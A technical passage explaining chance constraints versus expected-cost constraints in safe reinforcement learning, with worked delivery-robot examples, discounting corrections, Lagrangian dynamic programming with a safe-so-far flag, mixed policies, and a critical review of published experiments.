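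The multiplier λ measures how hard the constraint is to satisfy. If safe routes are nearly as fast as unsafe ones, permitting one more violation brings little extra reward, so λ is small and the stricter version gives up little reward. If the delivery robot could gain 2 points of reward for each extra expected violation, the bound on this loss would be 2 × 1,199 × 0.01, or about 24 points per delivery. Whether that is a large loss depends on how many points a delivery is worth.

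For long episodes, the extra term is close to $\hat\lambda\delta$. Chen and colleagues observe that this suggests the two problems become equivalent as δ approaches zero, but caution that the multiplier itself depends on δ. The problems are certainly equivalent at δ = 0, because an average count of zero and a failure probability of zero both mean that violations never happen. The bound can still depend on episode length, even though H does not appear explicitly in $\hat\lambda\delta$. If the penalty for a single violation stays the same, $\hat\lambda$ grows in proportion to H, and the bound grows with it.

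The theorem gives an upper bound on the loss, and the actual loss can be much smaller. When every episode ends at its first violation, the two problems are identical and the loss is zero, but the bound $\lambda(H-1)\delta$ can still be large.

Chen and colleagues tested the bound in a simulation where an agent had to cross a square map to a goal without entering any of five obstacles. They trained policies at a range of safety levels and measured each policy's safety as the share of 500 test episodes in which the agent touched no obstacle. The rewards under the chance constraint stayed below the bound, which was sometimes far too high but shrank as the required safety rose. In a version with a single large obstacle and a simpler type of policy, the rewards again stayed below the bound, but the bound did not clearly shrink.

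They attribute the difference to the simpler policy, which makes safe navigation harder and so raises the multiplier. That is plausible, but they also lengthened the episodes from 20 to 100 steps and changed the obstacles, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The simpler policy also has only 16 adjustable numbers, so it is far from meeting the theorem's assumption that the agent can represent any policy. For large neural networks, Chen and colleagues expect the theorem to hold with a small added error.

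### Where an episode begins and ends

In the earlier example of an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation at each step,

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = 0.001 \times H, \qquad P(N \ge 1) = 1 - 0.999^{H}.$$

| Steps per episode | Average violations | Failed episodes | Violation rate per step for 1% failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 1 in 995 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 in 9,950 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63.2% | 1 in 99,500 |
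| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 1 in 995,000 |

The agent behaves identically at every step in all four rows, but its failure rate goes from 1% to nearly 100%. For short episodes, the average count and the failure probability are almost equal because an episode rarely has two violations. Once the average count approaches 1, it is noticeably larger than the failure probability.

The same δ is therefore much stricter when it applies to a whole day of deliveries than to a single one. Suppose the robot makes 20 deliveries a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a violation. It would then have at least one violation on about 18% of days. To keep violations to at most 1% of days, the designer would have to set the limit per delivery at about 1 in 2,000.

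Without independence, even this conversion is impossible. If the robot makes 20 deliveries a day and 1% of deliveries have a violation, the share of days with a violation could be anywhere from 1%, when all the violations fall on the same icy days, to 20%, when no day has more than one. An average count is easier to convert because it doesn't depend on how the violations cluster. An average of 0.01 violations per delivery is an average of 0.2 per day.

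The average count has its own weakness, because it depends on the length of a step. If the robot leans against someone for three seconds, it commits three violations at one step per second and 150 at 50 steps per second, but the episode fails once in either case. If such a contact were the only possible violation, $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta$ would allow it in at most a fraction $\delta/3$ of episodes at the slower rate and $\delta/150$ at the faster one. The faster step rate makes the sufficient version 50 times stricter without making the street any safer. A designer can avoid this by counting each continuous contact as one violation.

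### Discounting

Many learning algorithms multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, and discount safety costs the same way. It may be reasonable to prefer earlier rewards, but a collision at the end of a delivery fails the run just as one at the start does.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) work out how much discounting can reduce safety. They train walking robots in ten-second episodes with 50 decisions per second, or 500 steps per episode. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 has a weight of $0.99^{499}$, or about 0.0066, so it counts about 1/150 as much as a violation at step 1.

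The constraint they start from is the sufficient version with every step discounted:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} c_t\Big] \le \frac{\delta}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}.$$

With γ = 1, this is $\mathbb{E}[N] \le \delta$. With γ = 0.99, H = 500 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.0099. A policy that commits exactly one violation per episode, at step 500, has a discounted cost of 0.0066, so it satisfies the constraint even though it fails every episode.

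To find what the constraint does guarantee, Mestres and colleagues note that no step has a smaller weight than the last one, $\gamma^{H-1}$. Dividing the discounted count by this weight gives a number at least as large as the undiscounted count, and so

$$P(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{1}{\gamma^{H-1}}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} c_t\Big] \le \delta\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{-k}.$$

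The factor κ is 1 without discounting and grows as γ falls or the episode gets longer, so discounting weakens the guarantee from δ to δκ. To restore the guarantee of δ, Mestres and colleagues divide the allowance per step by κ, replacing $\delta/H$ with $\delta/(H\kappa)$. The right-hand side of the constraint then simplifies to $\gamma^{H-1}\delta$.

For a 500-step episode with δ = 0.05, the numbers are as follows:

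| γ | Weight of a violation at step 500 | Uncorrected budget | Failure probability it guarantees | Corrected budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.050 | at most 5% | 0.050 |
| 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.039 | at most 6.5% | 0.030 |
| 0.99 | 0.0066 | 0.0099 | none | 0.00033 |

The corrected budget is safe because it is set as if every violation came at the last step, where the weight is lowest. This makes it very strict about early violations. With γ = 0.99, a policy whose only risk comes at the first step may fail in just 0.033% of episodes, although the designer allowed 5%.

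Paternain and colleagues derive the same budget for tasks with no natural end, where they guarantee safety only up to a chosen step. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and a 1,000-step guarantee, the expected discounted number of violations has to stay below about 4.3 × 10⁻⁷.

The simplest remedy is to leave safety costs undiscounted, even if the reward is discounted. But Mestres and colleagues used γ below 1 in their robot experiments because it worked better in practice, along with a cost that rises smoothly as the robot nears the edge of the safe set. They also report that the robots were safer than the theoretical guarantees required. Discounting the safety cost is a reasonable compromise when the discount factor is very close to 1 and the episode is short, because little is lost. For long episodes, one can infer almost nothing about how often the agent fails from a discounted safety cost alone.

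### Four neighbouring constraints

Some safety methods impose a separate limit at every step, such as at most a 1% chance of a violation. Over 100 steps, an agent at this limit would fail 63% of its episodes if violations were independent, and all of them if each episode had exactly one violation at a random step. A limit of δ/H at each step guarantees the chance constraint, but it prevents the agent from using all of its allowed risk δ at one unavoidable busy crossing.

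Other methods limit the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold, as in $P(C > d) \le \delta$, where C is the episode's total cost. Lu and Yi call this form, with discounted costs, a "chance constraint". Jiang, Mai and colleagues also call it a value-at-risk constraint in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*. If every violation costs 1 and the threshold is 0, it is the same as limiting P(N ≥ 1). With a threshold of 5, an agent could have five violations in every episode and still comply, so this form suits minor events such as puddles, where a few are acceptable but many are not.

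An almost-sure constraint requires safety with probability 1. If it forbids any violation, it is the chance constraint with δ = 0. Random disturbances in the environment may make this impossible for any policy to satisfy, and according to the survey, stricter constraints of this kind usually lower the reward. Some versions only require the total cost to stay within a positive budget in every episode. With a budget of three violations, an agent could fail every episode and still satisfy the constraint, as long as no episode had more than three violations.

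Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share of episodes, such as the worst 1%. It depends on how bad the failures are, not only on whether episodes fail. If 1% of episodes fail with ten violations each, a chance constraint with δ = 0.01 is satisfied, but the average over the worst 1% is 10. That average is below 1 exactly when E[N] is below 0.01, because when fewer than 1% of episodes fail, the worst 1% contain all the violations. Jiang and colleagues use the name CVaR for a slightly different quantity, the expected amount by which the total cost exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0 and a cost of 1 per violation, a limit on that quantity is the ordinary expected-cost constraint.

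## Why the two constraints select different policies

For long episodes, the average number of violations can be far higher than the probability of failure. This can change the agent's behaviour, depending on which policies are available, as an example with three policies shows.

### Three delivery policies

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot has three finished policies and must pick one to use on every delivery. (Drawing a policy at random for each delivery would open further options.)

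- Policy A cuts through a crowded market square. It earns 10 points per delivery on average, and in 20% of deliveries it brushes against exactly one person.
- Policy B follows a road beside a cycle lane. It earns 9 points, but in 4% of deliveries it strays into the lane and takes 25 steps to get out. Every step in the lane is a violation.
- Policy C takes a long detour. It earns 6 points and never has a violation.

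| Policy | Reward | Failed deliveries per 100 | Violations per 100 deliveries | P(N ≥ 1) | E[N] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 100 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a chance constraint with δ = 0.05, A fails too often. B and C both comply, and the designer picks B because it earns more. Under an expected-cost constraint with d = 0.25, B averages four times the allowed number of violations. A and C comply, and the designer picks A, which fails one delivery in five. Lowering d to 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of deliveries fail, but it rules out both A and B. The designer is left with C, which earns a third less than B.

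The expectation counts all 25 steps of a lapse into the cycle lane, while the probability counts the lapse once. If the designer recorded each lapse as a single violation, B's average would drop from 1.00 to 0.04, and a limit of 0.05 on either measure would select B.

Without that change, no value of d selects B. When d is below 0.20, only C complies. From 0.20 upwards, A also complies, and it earns more than B or C. The expected-cost problem compares A and B only on reward and number of violations, and A is better on both. Raising d to 25δ = 1.25 to allow for B's long lapses does not help, because all three policies then comply and the designer still gets A, which has a failure rate of four times δ.

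Penalizing violations leads to the same result. If a policy loses λ points for each violation, A scores 10 − 0.2λ and B scores 9 − λ, so A scores higher than B at any penalty. If it loses λ points for each failed delivery instead, B scores 9 − 0.04λ and is the best of the three for any penalty between 6.25 and 75.

### Maximising the gated score

The designer could also set no limit and choose the policy with the highest gated score. Suppose that a policy's deliveries earn the same on average whether or not they contain a violation. The expected gated score is then the reward times the probability of a safe delivery:

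| Policy | Calculation | Gated score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 × 0.80 | 8.00 |
| B | 9 × 0.96 | 8.64 |
| C | 6 × 1.00 | 6.00 |

B wins, as it did under the chance constraint, but only because of the numbers in this example. If B failed 30% of its deliveries, it would score 9 × 0.70 = 6.3, and A would have the highest score despite its 20% failure rate. If A were unavailable, the designer would choose B over C and accept a failure rate six times the 5% limit.

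In general, a policy that earns $r$ and fails with probability $p$ beats a perfectly safe policy that earns $s$ whenever

$$p < 1 - \frac{s}{r}.$$

For B against C, the break-even failure rate is one in three, but it would be 89% if C earned only 1 point. The failure rate that is acceptable under the gated score therefore depends on how many points the designer happened to give for speed.

The gated score is sometimes stricter than the chance constraint. If C earned 8.9 points, it would beat B's gated score of 8.64, even though B satisfies δ = 0.05 and its reward is 0.1 points higher. Giving up 0.1 points to avoid all failures seems sensible, and a designer with no particular failure rate in mind may well prefer to choose policies by their gated score.

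The calculation changes if violations affect the reward. If B's failed deliveries all arrive too late to earn anything, all 9 of its points come from safe deliveries, so its gated score is 9.0. If A's failed deliveries earn 14 points each because pushing through the crowd saves time, they account for 2.8 of its 10 points, so its gated score is 7.2.

Schmid and colleagues use a similar objective, optimising performance only on runs that stay safe, but add a chance constraint that caps the probability of failure at δ. With δ = 0.05, this rules out a version of B that fails 30% of the time, however high its reward.

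### Landing a spacecraft below a speed limit

In practice, the policy an agent learns depends on the learning algorithm as well as the constraint. Chen and colleagues compared the two constraints in LunarLander, a standard simulation in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it softly on a pad. They counted a landing attempt as safe only if the craft's speed stayed below 0.9, in the simulator's units, throughout an episode of up to 1,000 steps. They aimed for 95% of attempts to be safe. They trained each method ten times and tested each policy on 200 attempts.

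| Method | Safe attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3 |
| Cumulative constraint | 89.0 |
| Probability constraint, SPG-REINFORCE | 93.3 |
| Probability constraint, SPG-Actor-Critic | 95.3 |

The cumulative constraint limits the average share of unsafe steps. The two probability-based methods share a different constraint, but each has its own way of estimating how an action affects the chance of a safe attempt. SPG-REINFORCE earned about as much reward as the cumulative method. SPG-Actor-Critic earned close to as much as the unconstrained agent, which scored above the 200 points needed to solve the task.

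The policies trained with the cumulative constraint kept fewer attempts safe, but they did not meet the sufficient version of that constraint. For 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the sufficient version requires 99.995% of steps to be safe, or an average of at most 0.05 violations per attempt. A policy that meets it keeps at least 95% of attempts safe. The policies trained with the cumulative constraint failed 11% of attempts, so they averaged at least 0.11 violations per attempt, more than twice the limit.

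Chen and colleagues give the 95% target for all the constrained methods but do not specify whether the cumulative method had to keep 95% or 99.995% of steps safe. If the threshold was 99.995%, the agent did not meet it in training, so the experiment shows how well each algorithm reached its target rather than which policy the constraint would have selected if the agent had met it.

A 95% threshold would let the lander break the speed limit for 50 steps out of 1,000 on every attempt. The unconstrained agent failed 15.7% of its attempts, so it would already have met this threshold unless those failed attempts averaged more than about 318 unsafe steps each. That seems a lot for a craft that has to slow down to land, so a 95% threshold would probably have had little effect on training.

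A missed target would not be unusual. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms for expected-cost constraints on PointGoal1, a simulated task in which a robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. The budget was an average cost of 25 per episode, but four algorithms produced policies with average costs between 47 and 55. The fifth averaged 19, with a return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best three.

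In the lander results, the algorithm also matters when the constraint stays the same. The two probability-based methods differ by 2.0 percentage points, nearly half the 4.3-point gap between the cumulative method and SPG-REINFORCE. SPG-REINFORCE is the fairer comparison for the cumulative method because the two earned similar rewards. That gap favours the chance constraint, but SPG-REINFORCE also missed the 95% target.

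### Two driving tasks

Chen and colleagues also used PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, a version with a car-like robot. Both tasks come from Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks for testing safe learning. They again trained each method ten times, but this time evaluated each policy five times.

| Task | Method | Return | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | No constraint (DDPG) | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59 ± 14.00 |
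| PointGoal1 | Cumulative (DDPG-Lagrangian) | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39 ± 14.43 |
| PointGoal1 | Probability (SPG-Actor-Critic) | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30 ± 5.34 |
| CarGoal1 | No constraint (DDPG) | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88 ± 39.94 |
| CarGoal1 | Cumulative (DDPG-Lagrangian) | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38 ± 29.81 |
| CarGoal1 | Probability (SPG-Actor-Critic) | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06 ± 2.02 |

In both tasks, the probability-constrained method has higher average return and higher average safety than the cumulative-constrained method. On PointGoal1, the returns differ by only 1.1 points, with spreads of about 6, so they are effectively tied. The difference of nearly 7 points on CarGoal1 is much more convincing.

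A few very unsafe runs may explain the differences in average safety on CarGoal1. If nine of the ten runs with the cumulative constraint were 99.3% safe and one was 0% safe, the average would be 89.4% and the standard deviation 29.8, almost exactly the numbers in the table. For the unconstrained method, eight runs at 99.85% and two at 0% would reproduce both numbers exactly. If so, all three methods were about 99% safe in a typical run, and the gap between the two constraints comes from a single run that was 0% safe.

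The meaning of the safety percentage is also unclear. Ten policies with five evaluations each make 50 evaluations. If each evaluation were one episode, the share of safe episodes would be a multiple of 2%, but none of the six figures is. Either each evaluation covered several episodes, or the percentage is the share of safe steps. A share of safe steps would not show whether the policies met the chance constraint.

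DDPG-Lagrangian and SPG-Actor-Critic also use different learning algorithms, and the cost limit that DDPG-Lagrangian had to meet is not reported. Chen and colleagues explain the better results by their theorem that the chance constraint allows at least as much reward as the sufficient cumulative constraint. But the theorem compares only the best possible policies under each constraint, and does not establish which algorithm will come closer to its own best policy. So while the CarGoal1 result is good evidence for SPG-Actor-Critic as a method, it is weak evidence about the constraints.

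### Changing the constraint and little else

A simpler experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the constraint. On their map with five obstacles, they trained the same type of policy with a bonus either for each safe step or only for an episode that was safe throughout, and they varied the size of each bonus. At the same share of safe episodes, the agents with the whole-episode bonus generally received more reward.

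This fits the three-policy example, where a penalty per violation never selects B and a penalty per failed delivery often does. The comparison favours the whole-episode bonus because it evaluates policies on the same quantity that this bonus rewards. A plot of return against the average number of violations should, in theory, favour the bonus per safe step.

Lu and Yi kept even more of the setup the same. Their agent controls a battery on a small test model of a power grid, and at each step it charges, discharges or does nothing. The safety cost measures how badly the grid's power lines are overloaded. The chance constraint allows a total discounted overload above 0.3 in at most 15% of runs, so it limits only large totals.

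The alternative limits the expected overload to 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. Any policy that meets this limit also satisfies the chance constraint, because if more than 15% of runs had an overload above 0.3, those runs alone would push the average above 0.045. Both versions used the same estimates of the environment and the same allowance for estimation error.

The best return was 4.46376 under the chance constraint and 4.45525 under the expected-cost limit. The expected-cost version also allowed random choice among policies, which cannot lower the best return, so the lower return comes from the stricter limit. The gap is in the direction expected from theory, but it is only about 0.2%. In the delivery example, switching from B to C because of the stricter limit reduces the reward by a third.

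The expected-cost limit also required far more data than the chance constraint. With 5,000 samples for each state-action pair, all 60 trials under the chance constraint found the best policy. Under the expected-cost limit, Lu and Yi could not certify any policy with 10,000 samples, and even with a million, the average return was still slightly below its maximum.

In another comparison, changing the safety measure did not affect whether policies were safe. Tetteh and Fleming trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, to run without exceeding a speed limit. Each step above the limit added 1 to the cost, and the budget was 25 per episode. One version of their algorithm penalised the predicted average cost, and another penalised the average of the worst quarter of predicted costs. They called a policy safe if the worst 10% of its test episodes had an average cost of at most 25. Both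 versions were safe by this standard in all three training runs on each robot, and on Hopper the version that penalised the average cost earned more reward.

This is probably because violations had almost disappeared. With the worst-quarter penalty, the policies had an average cost of 0 on HalfCheetah and 0.1 on Hopper. When almost no episodes have violations, the average, the worst cases and the failure probability are all close to zero. Tetteh and Fleming also fixed the strength of the penalty in advance, so the experiment did not test what happens when an agent uses up its safety budget.

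Their navigation results show the opposite difficulty. They tried four ways of tightening the constraint, including penalties on the worst episodes, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and a button-pressing task. As the penalties grew, returns fell towards zero while the worst 10% of episodes stayed far over budget. In a separate test on the button task, one of their policies both stayed within budget and earned a high return in only 7% of episodes.

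Switching constraints therefore helps only if the agent can learn a policy like B, which earns nearly as much reward as A and fails much less often. If the agent can find only policies that earn well but fail often, or policies that stay safe but earn almost nothing, finding a better policy matters much more than the choice of constraint.

### Matching the constraint to the harm

Whether B is really safer than A depends on how much harm the later violations in an episode do. Suppose the first violation does 1 unit of harm and each later one does $w$ units. Then the average harm per delivery is

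$$\text{A: } 0.20 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.04 \times (1 + 24w) = 0.04 + 0.96w.$$

B does less harm than A if $w$ is below 1/6. The chance constraint measures harm as if $w$ were 0, and the expected-cost constraint as if it were 1.

#### Harms that add up

The expected-cost constraint suits harms where the tenth violation is about as bad as the first. Suppose each violation is a second in which a machine exposes a worker to radiation. Over 100 runs, A exposes workers for 20 seconds in total and B for 100. A is the better choice because B's total dose is five times higher, even though A has violations in more runs. The constraint also suits wear, where each overload slightly shortens the life of a gearbox or battery, and minor faults such as driving through puddles.

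*MDPO* (2026), a method for training dexterous robots, makes a related distinction. It uses a cumulative constraint to limit the build-up of unsafe behaviour and a separate constraint to limit the highest risk at any moment.

The expected-cost constraint can also be easier to train with. Mestres and colleagues found that training directly on whether an episode was safe tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse. They instead trained their walking robots and drone on a cumulative cost, then measured the share of episodes with any violation. An expected cost can be a useful training signal even when designers mainly care about failed episodes, provided they check the failure rate afterwards.

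However, an average does not show how the harm is distributed. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but in one episode in ten the cost is four times the budget. If each episode involved a different worker and the cost were a radiation dose, the low average would not help the ten workers who received the high dose. A limit on the probability of exceeding a safe dose would protect them better than a limit on the average.

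#### Harms done by the first event

The chance constraint suits cases where the first violation does nearly all the damage. A laboratory robot that touches a sterile sample has ruined it, however long the contact lasts. If an AI agent posts a customer's password on a public page, posting it another 24 times adds little harm. Policy A would expose passwords in 20 runs out of 100 and Policy B in four, so B is clearly better, although it makes five times as many posts in total.

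*Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) names drone flight planning and planetary exploration as natural uses. In both, the vehicle must stay safe with high probability throughout a mission of limited length. A rover that gets stuck in a crater fails its mission regardless of how long it stays there.

#### Harms of both kinds

The delivery robot does not fit fully into either group, because its run fails at the first collision but a second collision still hurts a second person. If each of B's 25 steps in the cycle lane knocked over a different cyclist, B would injure 100 people per 100 deliveries, while A brushes against 20. A designer who looked only at the chance constraint would choose B, which hurts five times as many people. If the lane is usually empty and the only problem is that the robot should not be there, $w$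 is small and B is the better choice.

A rule that fails the run after one violation doesn't by itself justify using only a chance constraint, because the designer still has to judge how much harm can follow.

Under both limits, δ = 0.05 and d = 0.25, A fails too often and B has too many violations, so only C remains, at 6 points. Before settling for C, the designer could try to make B leave the cycle lane sooner. If B got out in 6 steps instead of 25, it would average 0.04 × 6 = 0.24 violations per delivery and meet both limits. If it also still earned 9 points, its reward would be 50% higher than C's.

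## Computing the best policy when the environment is known

When the probability of every outcome is known, an agent can compute its best policy without trial and error. But the usual backward calculation doesn't work under a chance constraint, because the right action can depend on whether the episode already contains a violation.

### One more bit in the state

Suppose the delivery robot has two junctions left to cross. At each one it can wait for the signal, which is always safe, or dash.

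| | Points for waiting | Points for dashing | Chance that a dash is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 1 | 4 | 10% |
| Second junction | 1 | 3 | 20% |

With δ = 0.10, the robot can dash at the first junction. If it hits no one, it has to wait at the second. If it hits someone, the episode has already failed, so dashing again earns 2 more points than waiting without raising the failure probability. The expected reward is 4 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.2.

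Ordinary dynamic programming cannot find this policy because it stores one action for each state and step, and the robot's state at the second junction (its position, speed and time left) is the same in both cases. A robot that always waits there earns 5 points, and one that always dashes fails in 28% of episodes.

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* solves the problem by adding the safe-so-far flag to the state. The flag $b_t$ starts at $b_1 = 1$ and changes by the rule

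$$b_{t+1} = b_t\,(1 - c_t),$$

so it drops to 0 at the first violation and stays there. The enlarged state $(s, b)$ satisfies the Markov condition again, and there are at most twice as many states as before.

The flag also makes it possible to charge for the first violation only. Let the cost of step $t$ be $b_t c_t$, which is 1 if the step is a violation and the episode was safe until then. In an episode that is safe at step 1 and unsafe at steps 2 and 3, the costs are as follows:

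| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, $c_t$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flag before the step, $b_t$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| First-violation cost, $b_t c_t$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By the rule for the flag, $b_t c_t = b_t - b_{t+1}$. When we add these differences over the episode, everything cancels except the first flag and the last:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} b_t c_t = b_1 - b_{H+1} = 1 - b_{H+1}.$$

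The total cost is 1 if the episode failed and 0 if it did not, so its expected value is P(N ≥ 1). The chance constraint is therefore an expected-cost constraint on the enlarged state with d = δ, and the theory of constrained Markov decision processes applies to it exactly. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) uses the same first-violation cost for tasks that never end.

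### The recursion for a fixed price

A Bellman equation has no place for a constraint, so the usual approach is to turn the constraint into a price. Suppose the agent receives a bonus λ at the end of every episode in which the flag is still 1. This λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and it is the price in reward of one failed episode. Let $W_t(s, b)$ be the most that the agent can still expect from step $t$ onward, including the bonus. After the last step,

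$$W_{H+1}(s, 1) = \lambda, \qquad W_{H+1}(s, 0) = 0,$$

and for every earlier step

$$W_t(s,b) = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\, W_{t+1}(s',\, b\,(1-c_t)) \,\big] \Big).$$

The expectation covers the next state $s'$ and, where it depends on chance, whether the step is a violation.

For λ = 20 in the two-junction problem, the calculation starts at the second junction. If the flag is 1, dashing is worth 3 + 0.8 × 20 = 19 and waiting is worth 1 + 20 = 21, so the robot waits. If the flag is 0, the bonus is already lost. Dashing is then worth 3 and waiting 1, so the robot dashes.

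At the first junction, the flag is 1. Waiting is worth 1 + 21 = 22 and dashing is worth 4 + 0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 3 = 23.2, so the robot dashes. This is the policy that earns 5.2 points and fails in 10% of episodes.

The same calculation for other values of λ gives three policies:

| Bonus λ | First junction | Second junction, flag 1 | Second junction, flag 0 | Reward | Failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
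| below 10 | dash | dash | dash | 7.0 | 28% |
| 10 to 32 | dash | wait | dash | 5.2 | 10% |
| above 32 | wait | wait | never occurs | 2.0 | 0% |

If the flag is 0 at the second junction, the robot dashes, whatever the size of the bonus. A failed episode cannot earn the bonus, so λ has no effect on what the robot does after failing. An algorithm can therefore solve the flag-0 half of the problem once and re-solve only the flag-1 half when λ changes.

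### Searching for the right price

The designer specifies δ, and the algorithm has to find the matching λ. It can do this by bisection, because raising the bonus λ never makes the best policy less safe.

The search starts with two checks. If the best policy at λ = 0 fails in at most a fraction δ of episodes, the constraint makes no difference and the search ends. If even the safest policy fails in more than a fraction δ of episodes, no policy can satisfy the constraint.

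Otherwise the search needs an upper limit for λ. Let $R_{\text{top}}$ be the highest reward without any constraint, and let $R_{\text{safe}}$ and $p_{\text{safe}}$ be the reward and failure probability of the safest policy. The limit is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{R_{\text{top}} - R_{\text{safe}}}{\delta - p_{\text{safe}}}.$$

With a bonus this large, a policy whose failure probability exceeds δ will, compared with the safest policy, lose more in bonuses than it can gain in reward.

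For the two junctions with δ = 0.05, the upper limit on the penalty is (7 − 2)/0.05 = 100. The algorithm first tries the midpoint, 50, and the resulting policy never fails, so the right penalty is at most 50. At 25, the policy fails in 10% of episodes, so the right penalty is above 25. The algorithm then tries 37.5 and 31.25, and the interval narrows toward 32.

Each value of λ also gives a ceiling on what any permitted policy can earn. A policy that satisfies the constraint collects the bonus with probability at least 1 − δ, so its expected reward is at most

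$$W_1(s_1, 1) - \lambda\,(1 - \delta),$$

where $s_1$ is the starting state. At λ = 32 the ceiling is 34 − 32 × 0.95 = 3.6 points, and no other price gives a lower one. But only one of the policies in the table meets the limit of 5%, and it earns just 2 points.

### Why the best policy may need a coin toss

No value of λ produces a policy that fails in exactly 5% of episodes. The failure rate is 10% just below λ = 32 and zero just above it. The robot can still reach 5% with a mixed policy, tossing a fair coin before each episode to choose which of the two policies to follow throughout. It then earns 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.6 points on average, the most any policy can earn within the 5% limit.

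The earlier example with A (the market square), B (the cycle lane) and C (the detour) works the same way. Under a chance constraint with δ = 0.05, A fails too often at 20%, while B uses only 4 of the 5 percentage points. If the robot uses A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, the limit requires

$$0.20\,q + 0.04\,(1 - q) = 0.05,$$

so $q = 0.0625$, or one delivery in 16. The reward rises from 9 to 9.0625. The matching price is the extra reward of A divided by its extra failure probability, 1/0.16 = 6.25. With that bonus, A scores 10 + 6.25 × 0.80 = 15 and B scores 9 + 6.25 × 0.96 = 15. Because the two policies tie, every mixture of them scores 15 as well, and the designer can pick the one that meets the limit exactly.

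Mixing policies also helps under the expected-cost constraint. With d = 0.05, the best single policy is C, which earns 6 points, but using A for 25% of deliveries and C for the other 75% earns an average of 7.

| Limit | Best mixture | Reward | Failed deliveries per 100 | Violations per 100 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(N ≥ 1) ≤ 0.05 | A 6.25%, B 93.75% | 9.0625 | 5 | 95 |
| E[N] ≤ 0.05 | A 25%, C 75% | 7.0 | 5 | 5 |

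Both mixtures fail in exactly 5% of deliveries. The first earns 2 points more but has 19 times as many violations, nearly all of them during B's long stretches in the cycle lane.

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* proves that a mixture of two policies is always enough, even for harder problems. Each policy is deterministic and chooses its action from the current state, the step number and the flag.

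The reason is geometric. Each deterministic policy is a point on a graph with failure probability on one axis and reward on the other. A mixture of two policies lies on the straight line between their points, and all mixtures together fill the smallest convex shape around the points. The best reward at failure probability δ lies on the upper edge of that shape, either at a corner, which is a single policy, or on a straight stretch between two corners, which is a mixture of two policies. If the upper edge has no straight stretches, a single deterministic policy is optimal for any δ. This can happen when the agent's choices vary continuously, as with speed or steering angle.

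The search by halving supplies the two policies. At any point it has one price that is too low and one that is high enough, and it mixes the policies that belong to them so that the failure probability equals δ. After M halvings, the mixture earns at most

$$\frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{2^{M}}$$

less than the best possible policy. With a limit of 100, ten halvings bring the loss below 0.025 points.

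### Finding the two policies exactly

Repeated halving only approaches the right penalty, so it generally never reaches the exact optimum. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that finds the exact optimum in a finite number of calculations when there are finitely many states and actions.

The first linear program treats λ and all the values $W_t(s,b)$ as unknowns. It minimizes $W_1(s_1,1) - \lambda(1-\delta)$, an upper bound on the reward, while requiring each value to be at least as large as the corresponding expression in the recursion for every action. The solution gives the right λ, but only the starting state's value has to be correct, so the other values may be too high to reveal the best actions. A second linear program keeps λ fixed and corrects the values in all the other states.

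Several policies may tie at this λ. Schmid and colleagues, whose problems minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, compute the lowest-cost and the safest of the tied policies and mix them. In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a target with a probability of 60%. The lowest-cost tied policy succeeded in 51.7% of runs at a cost of 10.45, and the safest in 64.0% at a cost of 13.57. Using the safest in about 67% of runs gives a success rate of exactly 60%, at a cost of 12.55. The safest policy overall would have succeeded in 88% of runs, but at twice the cost.

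In another test, the robot had to stay out of unsafe areas for 15 steps with a probability of 90%. A single policy met this target exactly, so no coin toss was needed. But the method needs a finite list of states, so it had divided the robot's map into an 11 × 11 grid. The policy was optimal for that grid, but when Schmid and colleagues ran it on the original continuous model, the robot stayed safe in only 86.4% of runs.

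### Dividing the risk among the steps

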